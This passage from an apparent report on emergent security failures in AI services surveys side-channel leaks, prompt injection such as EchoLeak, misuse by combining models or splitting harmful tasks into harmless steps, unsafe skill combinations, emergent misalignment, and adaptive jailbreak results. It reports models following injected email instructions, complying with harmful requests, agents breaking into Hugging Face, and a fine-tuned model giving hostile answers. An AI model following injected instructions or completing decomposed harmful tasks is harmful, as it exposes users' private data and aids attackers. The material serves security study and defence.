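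*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, a large gateway. Customers shared caches at all three providers when they connected through OpenRouter, but not when they connected directly. Through OpenRouter, 100% of the test requests to Groq hit text that another account had stored, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider accounts.

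This is a clearer emergent failure than the original shared cache, which leaked by itself. Here the provider separates organisations and the gateway forwards requests, as each promised. Fahey points out that both companies might miss the problem unless they test for it. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

Providers charge less for cached tokens, so many of them report how many tokens came from the cache. Attackers can often read this count instead of timing responses.

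The problem extends beyond one gateway. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) connected five open-source gateways to OpenAI and Anthropic. None gave customers separate provider accounts by default, and with a shared account, all five let one customer detect another's cached prompts. The researchers also found the leak on OpenRouter, for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic.

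They also went further than the 2024 audit. On one live route, they recovered eight consecutive pieces of a text they had planted themselves. This was much easier than reading a stranger's prompt, because the text was one of only 65,536 possibilities, but it weakens the earlier reassurance that extraction was impractical.

Anthropic allows an organisation up to 100 separate workspaces, so a gateway that relies on workspaces to separate more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a rule for every route a request can take, including retries and backup providers. Either each customer gets a domain that the provider keeps separate, or a label derived from the customer's identity must reach every point where the system reads or writes the cache, because replacing the label at any step reopens the leak.

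Gu and colleagues had expected services to lose little by giving each user a private cache, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Coding agents have made such prompts more common. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public sets of agent instructions, each of which put between 1,559 and 8,794 identical tokens before the user's request. *Mirage* (2026) notes that giving every user a separate cache loses the benefit of sharing. Sun and colleagues suggest separating customers' caches only after the public instructions end, which raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5% in their model.

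### A small model that guesses ahead

Speculative decoding was directly inspired by speculative execution in processors. A large model can check several tokens at once in about the time it takes to write one. A small, fast model therefore drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them. If the large model agrees with all of them, the service keeps them. Otherwise, the service keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, uses the large model's token at that point, and starts drafting again from there. The large model still decides every token, so the answer should be as good as it would be without the drafts. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual speedup at two to five times.

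Easy text comes out in quick bursts and hard text comes out slowly, so the timing of the output depends on what the model is writing. This leak is simpler than Spectre because the number of correct guesses reveals something about the text even if the discarded draft leaves no trace.

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured what a network eavesdropper could learn from this rhythm. They ran models with five published speed-up methods and simulated conversations about either medicine or programming. After ten encrypted messages, they could identify the topic 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the method.

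Carlini and Nasr also tested commercial services, without knowing which methods the companies used. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the same time on easy and hard requests. The April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests as on hard ones, and each new version was easier to attack. Claude 3 Opus's server sometimes put several tokens in one network packet, which blurred the timing and at first made the model look fairly safe. But the size of a packet showed how many tokens it held. Using both timing and packet size, they could tell two known prompts apart every time.

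In these tests, the eavesdropper chose from a short list of possibilities. On the ChatGPT website, Carlini and Nasr distinguished medical questions from programming ones about 80% of the time, and picked the right language out of ten about half the time. The signatures also go out of date, and after a month an attack trained on GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

Wei and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, looked at packet sizes instead, since the service sends more tokens at once when the model's guesses are correct. They used 50 medical questions and four kinds of speculative decoding. An eavesdropper who knew the list would identify a patient's question 2% of the time by chance. The temperature setting in the table controls how much a model varies its wording.

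| Method | Where the guesses come from | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of existing text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases the same model produced earlier | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's internal calculations | 77.6% | 24% |

When the attacker had to train on similar questions instead of the exact ones, accuracy in identifying the patient's disease or symptoms fell to between 20% and 40%, which is still well above chance but much less alarming than the results in the table.

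The complete repairs add very different amounts of overhead. Padding every packet to the same size cut the attack's accuracy by 98%, but made the contents of each packet 230 times as large. Carlini and Nasr proposed sending one token at a fixed rate, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. At one token every 80 milliseconds, they estimated that this would add less than 10% to traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. A fixed rate doesn't hide the length of each token, so a service would also need to disguise sizes.

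### Topics in encrypted traffic

Even without speculative decoding, a chatbot's traffic can reveal the subject of a conversation. Chatbots usually send words as they produce them. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. In 2024, a team led by Roy Weiss used token lengths to reconstruct parts of chatbot answers, and Cloudflare responded by adding random padding.

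In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an internet provider or a government could use packet sizes and timings to identify conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 commercial models. They then trained classifiers to distinguish these conversations from 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

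They also estimated that, for 17 models, an attacker would find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic.

This estimate is uncertain. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had raised a false alarm, the true rate could still be about one in 3,900. That would produce two or three false alarms for every conversation on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution, and they tested only one topic. However, more training data improved the attack, and a real eavesdropper could watch one person over many conversations.

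The researchers describe the leak as an "emergent vulnerability" of common practices rather than a flaw in any one system. Each practice is reasonable on its own: generating text token by token, sending each token immediately, and using encryption that preserves length.

None of the three defences tested fully stopped the attack. On a model where they worked unusually poorly, random padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but required two to three times as much traffic. Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most other models.

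OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably made the attack impractical for now, but *NetEcho* (2025) describes the defences of seven widely used services as ineffective. It reports an average success rate of 95% at recovering conversations, including the user's own prompts.

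Later evidence shows that the underlying leak persists. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. They identified the model 97.7% of the time and which of six types of request was made 76.7% of the time. When several agents worked together, the traffic revealed which of ten kinds of task they were doing up to 90.7% of the time. But the researchers ran the models on their own server, so the results do not measure how well commercial defences work.

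### Requests processed together

Graphics processors work most efficiently on many requests at once, so services group requests into batches. In an ordinary language model, the calculation for one request doesn't depend on the others in its batch, but some further optimisations make it do so.

One case involves mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. In a version called expert-choice routing, each expert processes a fixed number of tokens, the ones in the whole batch that suit it best. This spreads the work evenly. Tokens that aren't assigned to any expert skip that step, which usually does little harm. However, one user's token can take a place that another user's token in the batch would have had.

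*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker could exploit this competition. If the attacker correctly guesses the victim's next token, the two tokens tie for an expert's last place. Batch order then breaks the tie, and the attacker can see the effect in the model's output for their own request. The researchers recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words this way.

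Yona and colleagues made the task much easier than it would be in practice by using only the first two layers of a model, limiting guesses to 26 letters and a space, and rounding some numbers to make ties more likely. The attacker also had a copy of the model and controlled which requests shared a batch. They say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems. The flaw is still a good example of an emergent failure, and Yona and colleagues draw the same lesson from it: "Studying any one component in isolation may give the appearance of safety."

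A more ordinary optimisation turned out to have a similar problem. To save time and memory, many services round a model's intermediate numbers to 256 evenly spaced levels. They can set the spacing from the largest and smallest numbers in the batch:

spacing = (largest − smallest) ÷ 255.

Suppose the attacker's numbers run from −1 to 1. The spacing is then about 0.0078, and 0.25 becomes roughly 0.251. If the victim's request contains a 2, the spacing grows to about 0.0118, and the attacker's 0.25 becomes roughly 0.247. The victim's number has slightly changed the attacker's answer.

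*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) used such changes to recover 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens when each batch held one attacker and one victim. The attacker has to know which model the service runs and see the probability the model assigns to its chosen token. Larger batches and varied hardware would add noise. The risky setting was the default in one mode of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, and in tools from PyTorch and ONNX Runtime.

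The fix is to calculate the spacing separately for each token, which many services already do because it is more accurate. According to Foerster and colleagues, it can also be faster on modern graphics processors.

### Could the designers have known?

Spectre had been public for about five years when speculative decoding for language models became popular, and cache timing attacks were much older. Researchers applied that knowledge quickly. Carlini and Nasr reported their attack to OpenAI in January 2024, roughly a year after the main papers on speculative decoding, whereas speculation in processors had gone unchallenged for decades. Wei and colleagues cite Spectre as their reason for asking whether speculation in language models was risky too. One of them, Gururaj Saileshwar, also worked on the Rowhammer attacks on graphics processors.

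When Gu and colleagues ran their audit, OpenAI and Anthropic already kept a separate prompt cache for each organisation using their chat models, and documented this. Yet OpenAI's embedding model shared one cache among all customers. Someone at OpenAI had evidently thought about who should share a cache, but that knowledge had not reached every product.

A warning did not always change what a company released. OpenAI heard about the timing attack in January 2024, but the version of GPT-4 it released that April leaked more through timing than the one before. Three months may have been too short to redesign the service, or OpenAI may have thought the risk was small.

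Some of the later leaks were harder to foresee, even for someone who knew about Spectre, because an engineer can know that shared caches leak without knowing which parts of a new system are shared. A gateway's developers would have needed to know how each provider divides its caches, and the people who wrote the rounding code may not have expected strangers to share a batch.

Carlini and Nasr hoped that AI companies could borrow existing solutions from computer security. Their paper suggested sending tokens at a fixed rate. When OpenAI and Microsoft repaired Whisper Leak the following year, they instead added random padding, which disguises the size of each message but leaves its timing visible.

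## What goes wrong when models are joined to tools and to each other?

The leaks in AI services reveal some information about what people ask a model and what it answers. A model with tools can do more harm, because it also searches files, runs programs and sends messages on somebody's behalf. Prompt injection is one of the most common techniques in the AI flaws that researchers report to Microsoft. In prompt injection, a model reads text that contains an instruction and treats the instruction as legitimate.

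### Three ordinary abilities

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one assistant three abilities: reading outside text, holding private data and communicating with the outside world. An email assistant can have all three. It reads messages from strangers to summarise them, it needs its owner's files to answer questions about their work, and it can send information out if it can reply to messages or open web pages.

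The attack works because the stranger's email can contain a request to the assistant, for example to find certain files and send them on. If the assistant never reads outside text, the stranger has no way to make the request. If the assistant has no access to private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it can't send anything out, it may still mislead its owner, but the stranger doesn't receive the files.

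Prompt injection is possible because of how the model receives its input. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that an application combines the user's request with outside text and gives the model the result. Models are trained to follow instructions, and they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are reading. Willison named the problem "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats text from a stranger as part of a command.

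An assistant can also leak information just by displaying a picture from an outsider's server, because the request for the picture can carry data. Microsoft adds that a tool can leak a single bit if an outsider can observe whether the assistant used it.

Willison lists 17 products and services in which people had found such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The suppliers usually fixed the flaws quickly by closing the route through which data left. These fixes don't protect people who build their own assistants from different suppliers' tools, because no supplier sees the whole combination. A single tool can also provide all three abilities, as did a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that could read public comments from strangers, read private projects and publish changes.

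### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An outsider could use it to obtain information over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the advisory of June 11, 2025, attributes the flaw to "AI command injection" and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes how an attacker sent an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot read the email in the background, followed the instructions and retrieved sensitive data from internal files. The victim didn't have to click on anything. According to United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot's search could reach emails, stored files and Teams conversations.

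| Part | Its ordinary job | What it did in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Accept messages from outside | Accepted the attacker's message |
| Search | Find material for the model to use | Gave the model both the message and private data |
| Permissions | Let Copilot read what its user may read | Allowed Copilot to read the user's data |
| Language model | Follow instructions written in ordinary language | Followed the attacker's instructions |

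The permission check correctly let Copilot read the data, just as memory protection in Spectre correctly lets a program read its own encryption key. But Copilot read the data for an outsider. The failed assumption was that an email from someone without access could not influence what Copilot did with private data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers as saying that such an email "should not be able to relate to privileged data".

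However, some parts of Copilot did not work as intended. Microsoft knew about this kind of attack and had tried to block it at several points. Adir Gruss of Aim Security, which found the flaw, told Goldman that these defences failed because AI is so unpredictable and attackers have so many ways in. Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw, attempting a fix in April 2025 and finding further problems in May. It said no customers had been affected.

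STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes a later Copilot flaw of the same kind, using the same words as the EchoLeak advisory. The later flaw was less severe, at 7.1 out of 10, and worked only if the victim took some action.

Microsoft calls the risk "inherent" in how current models work, and advises customers to assume that prompt injection will happen and design systems to contain it. Some of its defences only make an attack less likely, such as marking outside text so that the model can recognise it. Others guarantee that a particular attack will fail, for example by blocking a known route for data to leave or requiring the user to approve an email before Copilot sends it. These leave the model unchanged and remove one of the three abilities, at least for that action. Requiring approval also makes the assistant less convenient, which is probably why suppliers don't require it for everything.

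### Combining models that each pass a test

Companies usually test each model for misuse separately, but an attacker can use several together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested attacks that combine a leading model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that refuses fewer of them but often lacks the skill to carry them out.

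In the simplest experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The attacker asked the strong model for a secure program, which is a harmless request, and then had the weak model add the flaw. The researchers used 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw.

Other experiments involved explicit images and hacking scripts. For the scripts, the weak model invented related, harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. The researchers also had each model attempt the steps alone, to check that the benefit came from combining the models and not just from dividing the task. For each model alone, the table gives the better of its single-step and multi-step results.

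| Task | Models | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Program with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Explicit image in an unrealistic setting | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Hacking script | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

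The first row is the strongest evidence for the paper's argument. Mistral 7B, in the second row, succeeded about a quarter of the time alone, so it is hard to call safe. Llama 2 70B seemed safe mainly because it wrote poor programs. Claude 3 Opus supplied the missing skill without answering a harmful request, so making it refuse more reliably would not have helped.

The questions were also artificial, because Claude 3 Opus wrote them, and GPT-4 may have misjudged some answers. Jones and colleagues argue that judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large jump. An expert could add the flaw by hand, so the combination matters most when the attacker wants to automate the work or when no person involved has the skill.

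#### Does the risk grow with better models?

Jones and colleagues found that success tended to rise as either model improved, and they expected the risk to grow. Later results only partly agree. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested four large open models on hazardous biology questions, with and without help from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.34 alone, 0.71 with GPT-5 and 0.81 with Gemini. Qwen3 235B scored 0.73 alone, no higher with GPT-5, and 0.85 with Gemini.

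The gains were generally smaller than for a weaker open model, Qwen2.5 7B. This makes sense, because an open model that can already answer the questions needs less help. As open models improve, the combined score can rise even as the combination contributes less to it. Llama scored low on its own partly because it refused to answer, so the combination also worked around its refusals. The researchers had spent less effort tuning these attacks, so the gains might be larger in practice.

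*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) gives some support to the original prediction. It reports that larger models in a family can be more harmful when an attacker divides a task in the same way. The parts arrive in separate conversations, and each looks harmless. The proposed defence searches past conversations for requests that serve the same hidden purpose. Ordinary search tools do this poorly because they match similar wording, so the researchers trained a small model to recognise a shared aim.

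An attacker may not need a second model, because a model that judges each step of a task separately has no reason to refuse if no step reveals the harmful purpose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested single agents on harmful tasks divided into harmless-looking steps. The agents refused only about 2% to 6% of these tasks. Two of them succeeded 68% of the time and a third, Qwen, 32%. Most of the other attempts failed because the agents made mistakes in carrying out the work. In the 2024 experiment on planted flaws, by contrast, Claude 3 Opus scored zero when working alone because one of the steps was still an open request for the flaw.

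### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) presents a theorem that joining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights. Rules specify which capabilities together make another one possible. The closure of a set contains its capabilities and any others the rules can add, directly or in several steps. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

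The proof needs only three capabilities. Let *r* be reading private files, *s* sending data outside and *f* leaking private files, which is forbidden. The only rule is that *r* and *s* together make *f* possible. Then

cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, cl({*s*}) = {*s*}, but cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *f*}.

An agent that can only read files and an agent that can only send data are each safe alone, but together they can leak the files. This can happen only if some rule that determines what agents can do requires more than one capability. If every rule required just one, anything the pair could reach would depend on a single starting capability, and the agent with that capability could reach it alone.

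The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. The example includes a rule that combining *r* and *s* is dangerous, and the proof applies that rule once. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but considers the simplicity a strength because it shows that improving the individual components cannot remove the problem. McCullough's 1988 result about secrecy was more surprising, because nothing in the definition of a secure part referred to the failure that appeared when parts were connected.

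A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), translates the theorem into a standard language for logical rules. It concludes that any system with rules requiring several capabilities at once will have this problem. That conclusion is too strong, because such rules can be harmless. For instance, the travel assistant Spera uses as an example has a rule that combines a flight booking and a hotel booking to produce an itinerary.

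The more useful part of the framework is the procedure for computing a closure. It runs in time proportional to the size of the list of rules, so an engineer with a correct list can quickly check a new combination before using it.

Some of the first paper's other theorems are wrong. According to one, adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. But in the example above, adding *s* to nothing gains one capability, while adding it to {*r*} gains two, *s* and *f*. A guarantee about choosing capabilities one at a time depends on this theorem, so it fails too. According to another theorem, it is computationally hard to decide whether an unsafe set is minimal, meaning that removing any one capability would make it safe. But under Spera's definition, an engineer can decide this quickly by removing each capability in turn and recomputing the closure. The central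 theorem doesn't depend on either result.

The evidence about real systems is also uncertain. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public collections included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Two more collections, meant to provide independent confirmation, were still marked "pending". The follow-up paper, however, attributes the same percentage to a telecommunications system with 12 capabilities. The figure also counts all combinations, including harmless ones.

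### From possible combinations to real ones

Agents now come with add-ons called skills, bundles of instructions and programs that people download from public collections. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to them. If a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it must be safe too, but skills that are safe individually can be unsafe together. A reviewer who examines one skill at a time therefore cannot find failures that arise only when skills are combined.

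In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens among 1,520 skills from a collection called ClawHub. They looked for eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over a network, and for ten dangerous combinations of them. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no dangerous combination. An automatic scan of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills flagged 47,075, or 22%.

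Most of these warnings were false alarms. Two language models and then a person reviewed a sample of 200, and Wang and colleagues estimate from it that 18.2% of the warnings were real risks. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 27%. The 18.2% estimate still implies about 14,000 risky combinations in one collection, all of which would pass a check of each skill on its own.

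The researchers also tested whether models would use such a combination when a user directly asked them to do something harmful, in this case to download and run an unknown program. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 began the task in all 39 trials and completed both steps in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the researchers then kept the request the same and changed only the skills, the models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. The skills therefore did not cause the behaviour, and whether it happened depended on the model.

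*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) also separates how likely an agent is to follow a chain of skills from how much harm the chain would do. It locates much of the danger where one skill passes its output to another. Data from the first skill may become an instruction to the second, or advice may become permission to act.

A checker therefore needs more than each skill's name and description. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) records each skill's inputs, outputs and side effects, as well as how sensitive the data is, where it came from and who can see it.

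An alternative is to check every action as it happens, whichever add-on requested it. *AEROS* (2026) proposes this for robots, with one central set of rules covering collisions, physical limits and similar matters. Its developers argue that the robot then stays safe when add-ons are combined. That is reasonable for collisions, which the system can predict from the robot's position and next movement. Sending a message is harder to judge, because it is harmless unless the message contains something private. A central check could handle this too, but only if it tracked where the data came from.

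### What 150 incidents contain

Many failures of compound AI systems involve no attacker. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, sorted 150 incidents into 23 failure types. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or alert an engineer on duty.

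| Where the failure began | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers based on irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool delaying the whole system |
| Orchestration, which directs the other parts | 28 | Endless repeated attempts |
| Integration | 24 | Data in a format the next part doesn't expect |

In one incident, a company rebuilt its search index with a new embedding model but kept using the old one to turn users' questions into numbers. Each model worked on its own, but their numbers didn't match, so the search returned irrelevant documents and the language model wrote fluent answers based on them. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

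Such silent failures made up 51% of the incidents. They took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. Automatic checks usually tested whether each part was running and responding quickly, and the parts passed.

The collection can't show how common interaction failures are, because Paul and Nandy left out systems with only one AI component. The company reports came from a few organisations, and the open-source ones mostly involved two popular toolkits. Some incidents were fairly ordinary defects. One system repeated a failed request all weekend, costing $2,400, because nobody had set it to wait longer between attempts or to give up on that kind of error.

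The researchers then built a test system with six components and introduced one fault for each of the 23 types. They ran each test 100 times with and without several remedies. A "circuit breaker", which stops sending work to a failing component, reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. Checks on the quality of output passed between components caught 73% of silent failures. With three or more remedies, the system recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes instead of 28.7.

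These results show how well the remedies contain known faults, but not whether the remedies would reveal a new kind of failure. The comparison system also had only basic monitoring, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that many companies already do more.

### Several agents at once

When agents work together, one agent can build on another's mistake. Paul and Nandy cite 2026 work by Xie and colleagues in which a single planted error led to widespread failure among cooperating agents. Adding a protective layer that traced where claims came from raised the rate of successful defence from 32% to 89%. They also cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, which identified 14 types of failure in more than 1,600 records of multi-agent work. Some came from the system's design, others from agents working at cross purposes or from poor checking of the result.

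But Paul and Nandy also summarise a study by Zhu and colleagues, who examined 998 bug reports from two agent toolkits and found mostly familiar programming problems. Developers had misused the toolkits' functions, or the documentation no longer matched the software.

Agents may also cause trouble without making any mistakes. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores this in an electricity network where AI agents trade power. One risk is herding, where thousands of agents with similar forecasts each sensibly buy when power is cheap. If they all buy at once, the price jumps, and it may fall again when they all stop. Another risk is tacit collusion, where agents keep prices high without agreeing to. In a second scenario, about social welfare, agents might come to score people even though nobody designed a scoring system.

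Darius and colleagues built these scenarios from existing research, so the scenarios show what could happen but not how likely it is. A real failure occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Interaction, or a weak model?

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the failure would remain if every model behaved exactly as its developers wanted. Those that would remain are failures of interaction in the strict sense. The mismatched search index would still have failed, because both embedding models worked correctly. Herding could also still happen, since each agent's decision is sensible on its own.

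In the trials with harmful downloads, the model was the weak part. Haiku 4.5 carried out the same kind of request that Sonnet 4.6 refused, and removing the skills didn't help.

Failures that involve combinations of models are harder to classify. Claude 3 Opus did what its developers wanted, but the weaker model agreed to add a security flaw to a program, which a better-behaved model would have refused to do. The weaker model had passed its test because it lacked skill, and the combination supplied that skill. The failure therefore came partly from the interaction and partly from the weaker model itself. Dividing a harmful task into harmless-looking steps is closer to a pure interaction failure, because a model could handle every step properly and still complete the task.

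EchoLeak also has both elements. The model was a weak part, since one that reliably ignored instructions from strangers would have prevented the attack. Microsoft's filters were supposed to compensate for that weakness but did not. The same weakness would have done much less damage in a model without access to private files or a way to send them out. Meltdown is probably the closest hardware parallel, since it too depended on one identifiable weakness that became dangerous only in combination with other parts. Intel could correct that weakness in new chips, but nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably tell instructions from data. For now, engineers can be certain of stopping a particular attack only by changing the system around the model.

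## Which methods have found these failures in AI systems?

People found prompt injection by trying inputs by hand. A researcher studying something else came across emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour broadly. In some tests, automated search now finds more working attacks than people do, but someone first has to define what counts as a failure.

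### Prompt injection, found at least twice

Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) dates the first report of prompt injection to May 3, 2022. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI company, found the flaw while giving classification tasks to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He told OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble then kept the report private.

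In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3 would abandon a translation if the text contained a different instruction. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the flaw a day later and explained that it mattered because programmers were already building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events.

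OpenAI therefore knew about the flaw for more than four months while programmers who built on GPT-3 had no public warning. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, the flaw had no quick fix, so it was still there when other people found it. Cefalu published the report on September 22. He explained in a comment under Schneier's *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022) that the news coverage and real attacks had left little reason to keep it private.

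Outsiders found other failures too. Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, and Gu and colleagues detected shared prompt caches with a statistical test of response times. They could use the test on 17 companies' services because it did not depend on what the models answered.

### Emergent misalignment, found by luck

In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI explains how his team came upon the effect in late 2024 while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. In one experiment, the team tested whether a model trained to write insecure code, which hackers can exploit, could report that it did so. The experiment failed at first because OpenAI's training service rejected the data as harmful, so Betley removed suspicious-looking examples until the service accepted the rest.

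Betley asked the new model how well it was aligned with human values, and it rated itself much lower than the original model did. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested testing whether it was really misaligned by asking for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and eventually got a clearly hostile answer.

Betley thinks the team was very lucky. He doesn't know why he asked about alignment in an experiment about code. The published version of the question produces misaligned answers only about 5% of the time, so he could have seen a few harmless replies and stopped looking. The effect is also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of the 6,000 the team used, so a slightly stricter filter at OpenAI might have hidden the effect.

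Later work has supported the result. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected group of questions and 5.9% of a larger group, while the original almost never did. Researchers at Imperial College London got misaligned answers 40% of the time by training models on bad medical or risky financial advice. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

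It is disputed whether this is an emergent failure in the sense that applies to Spectre, where sound parts fail together. AI researchers often call a behaviour "emergent" if nobody trained the model to show it, whether or not it comes from combining parts. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that the training rewards malicious behaviour in one area and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. OpenAI researchers think the training strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already learned from its original data. Both explanations concern a single model and a flawed set of examples, not a combination of sound parts.

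The argument for including emergent misalignment is that the training worked as intended. The model learned to write insecure code, and the failure appeared in a property that the designers had not thought to check. Rushby lists an overlooked property as one of two ways a verified system can still fail. The other is an overlooked interaction between parts, which makes Spectre and the cache leaks through gateways hard to find, but emergent misalignment does not clearly involve such an interaction.

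### Red-teaming by people

Until recently, people were clearly better than programs at attacking AI models. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) studied defences against jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a model to break its own safety rules. People succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for automated attacks, but people could spread an attack over a whole conversation while the automated attacks sent a single message.

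*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who learn from failed attempts and adapt the attack to suit the defence. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Name | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
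| Extra wording in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra wording in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
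| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The tests differed between defences, so the table does not rank them. But the gap between old and new results is very large. MetaSecAlign, for example, had stopped all but 2% of the attacks in a fixed test.

On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and people succeeded 100%. The 100% is a collective score for more than 500 people, who competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one of them eventually won each of the 40 challenges, but most individual attempts failed.

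Finding these failures can take many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A low rate per attempt is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed with probability

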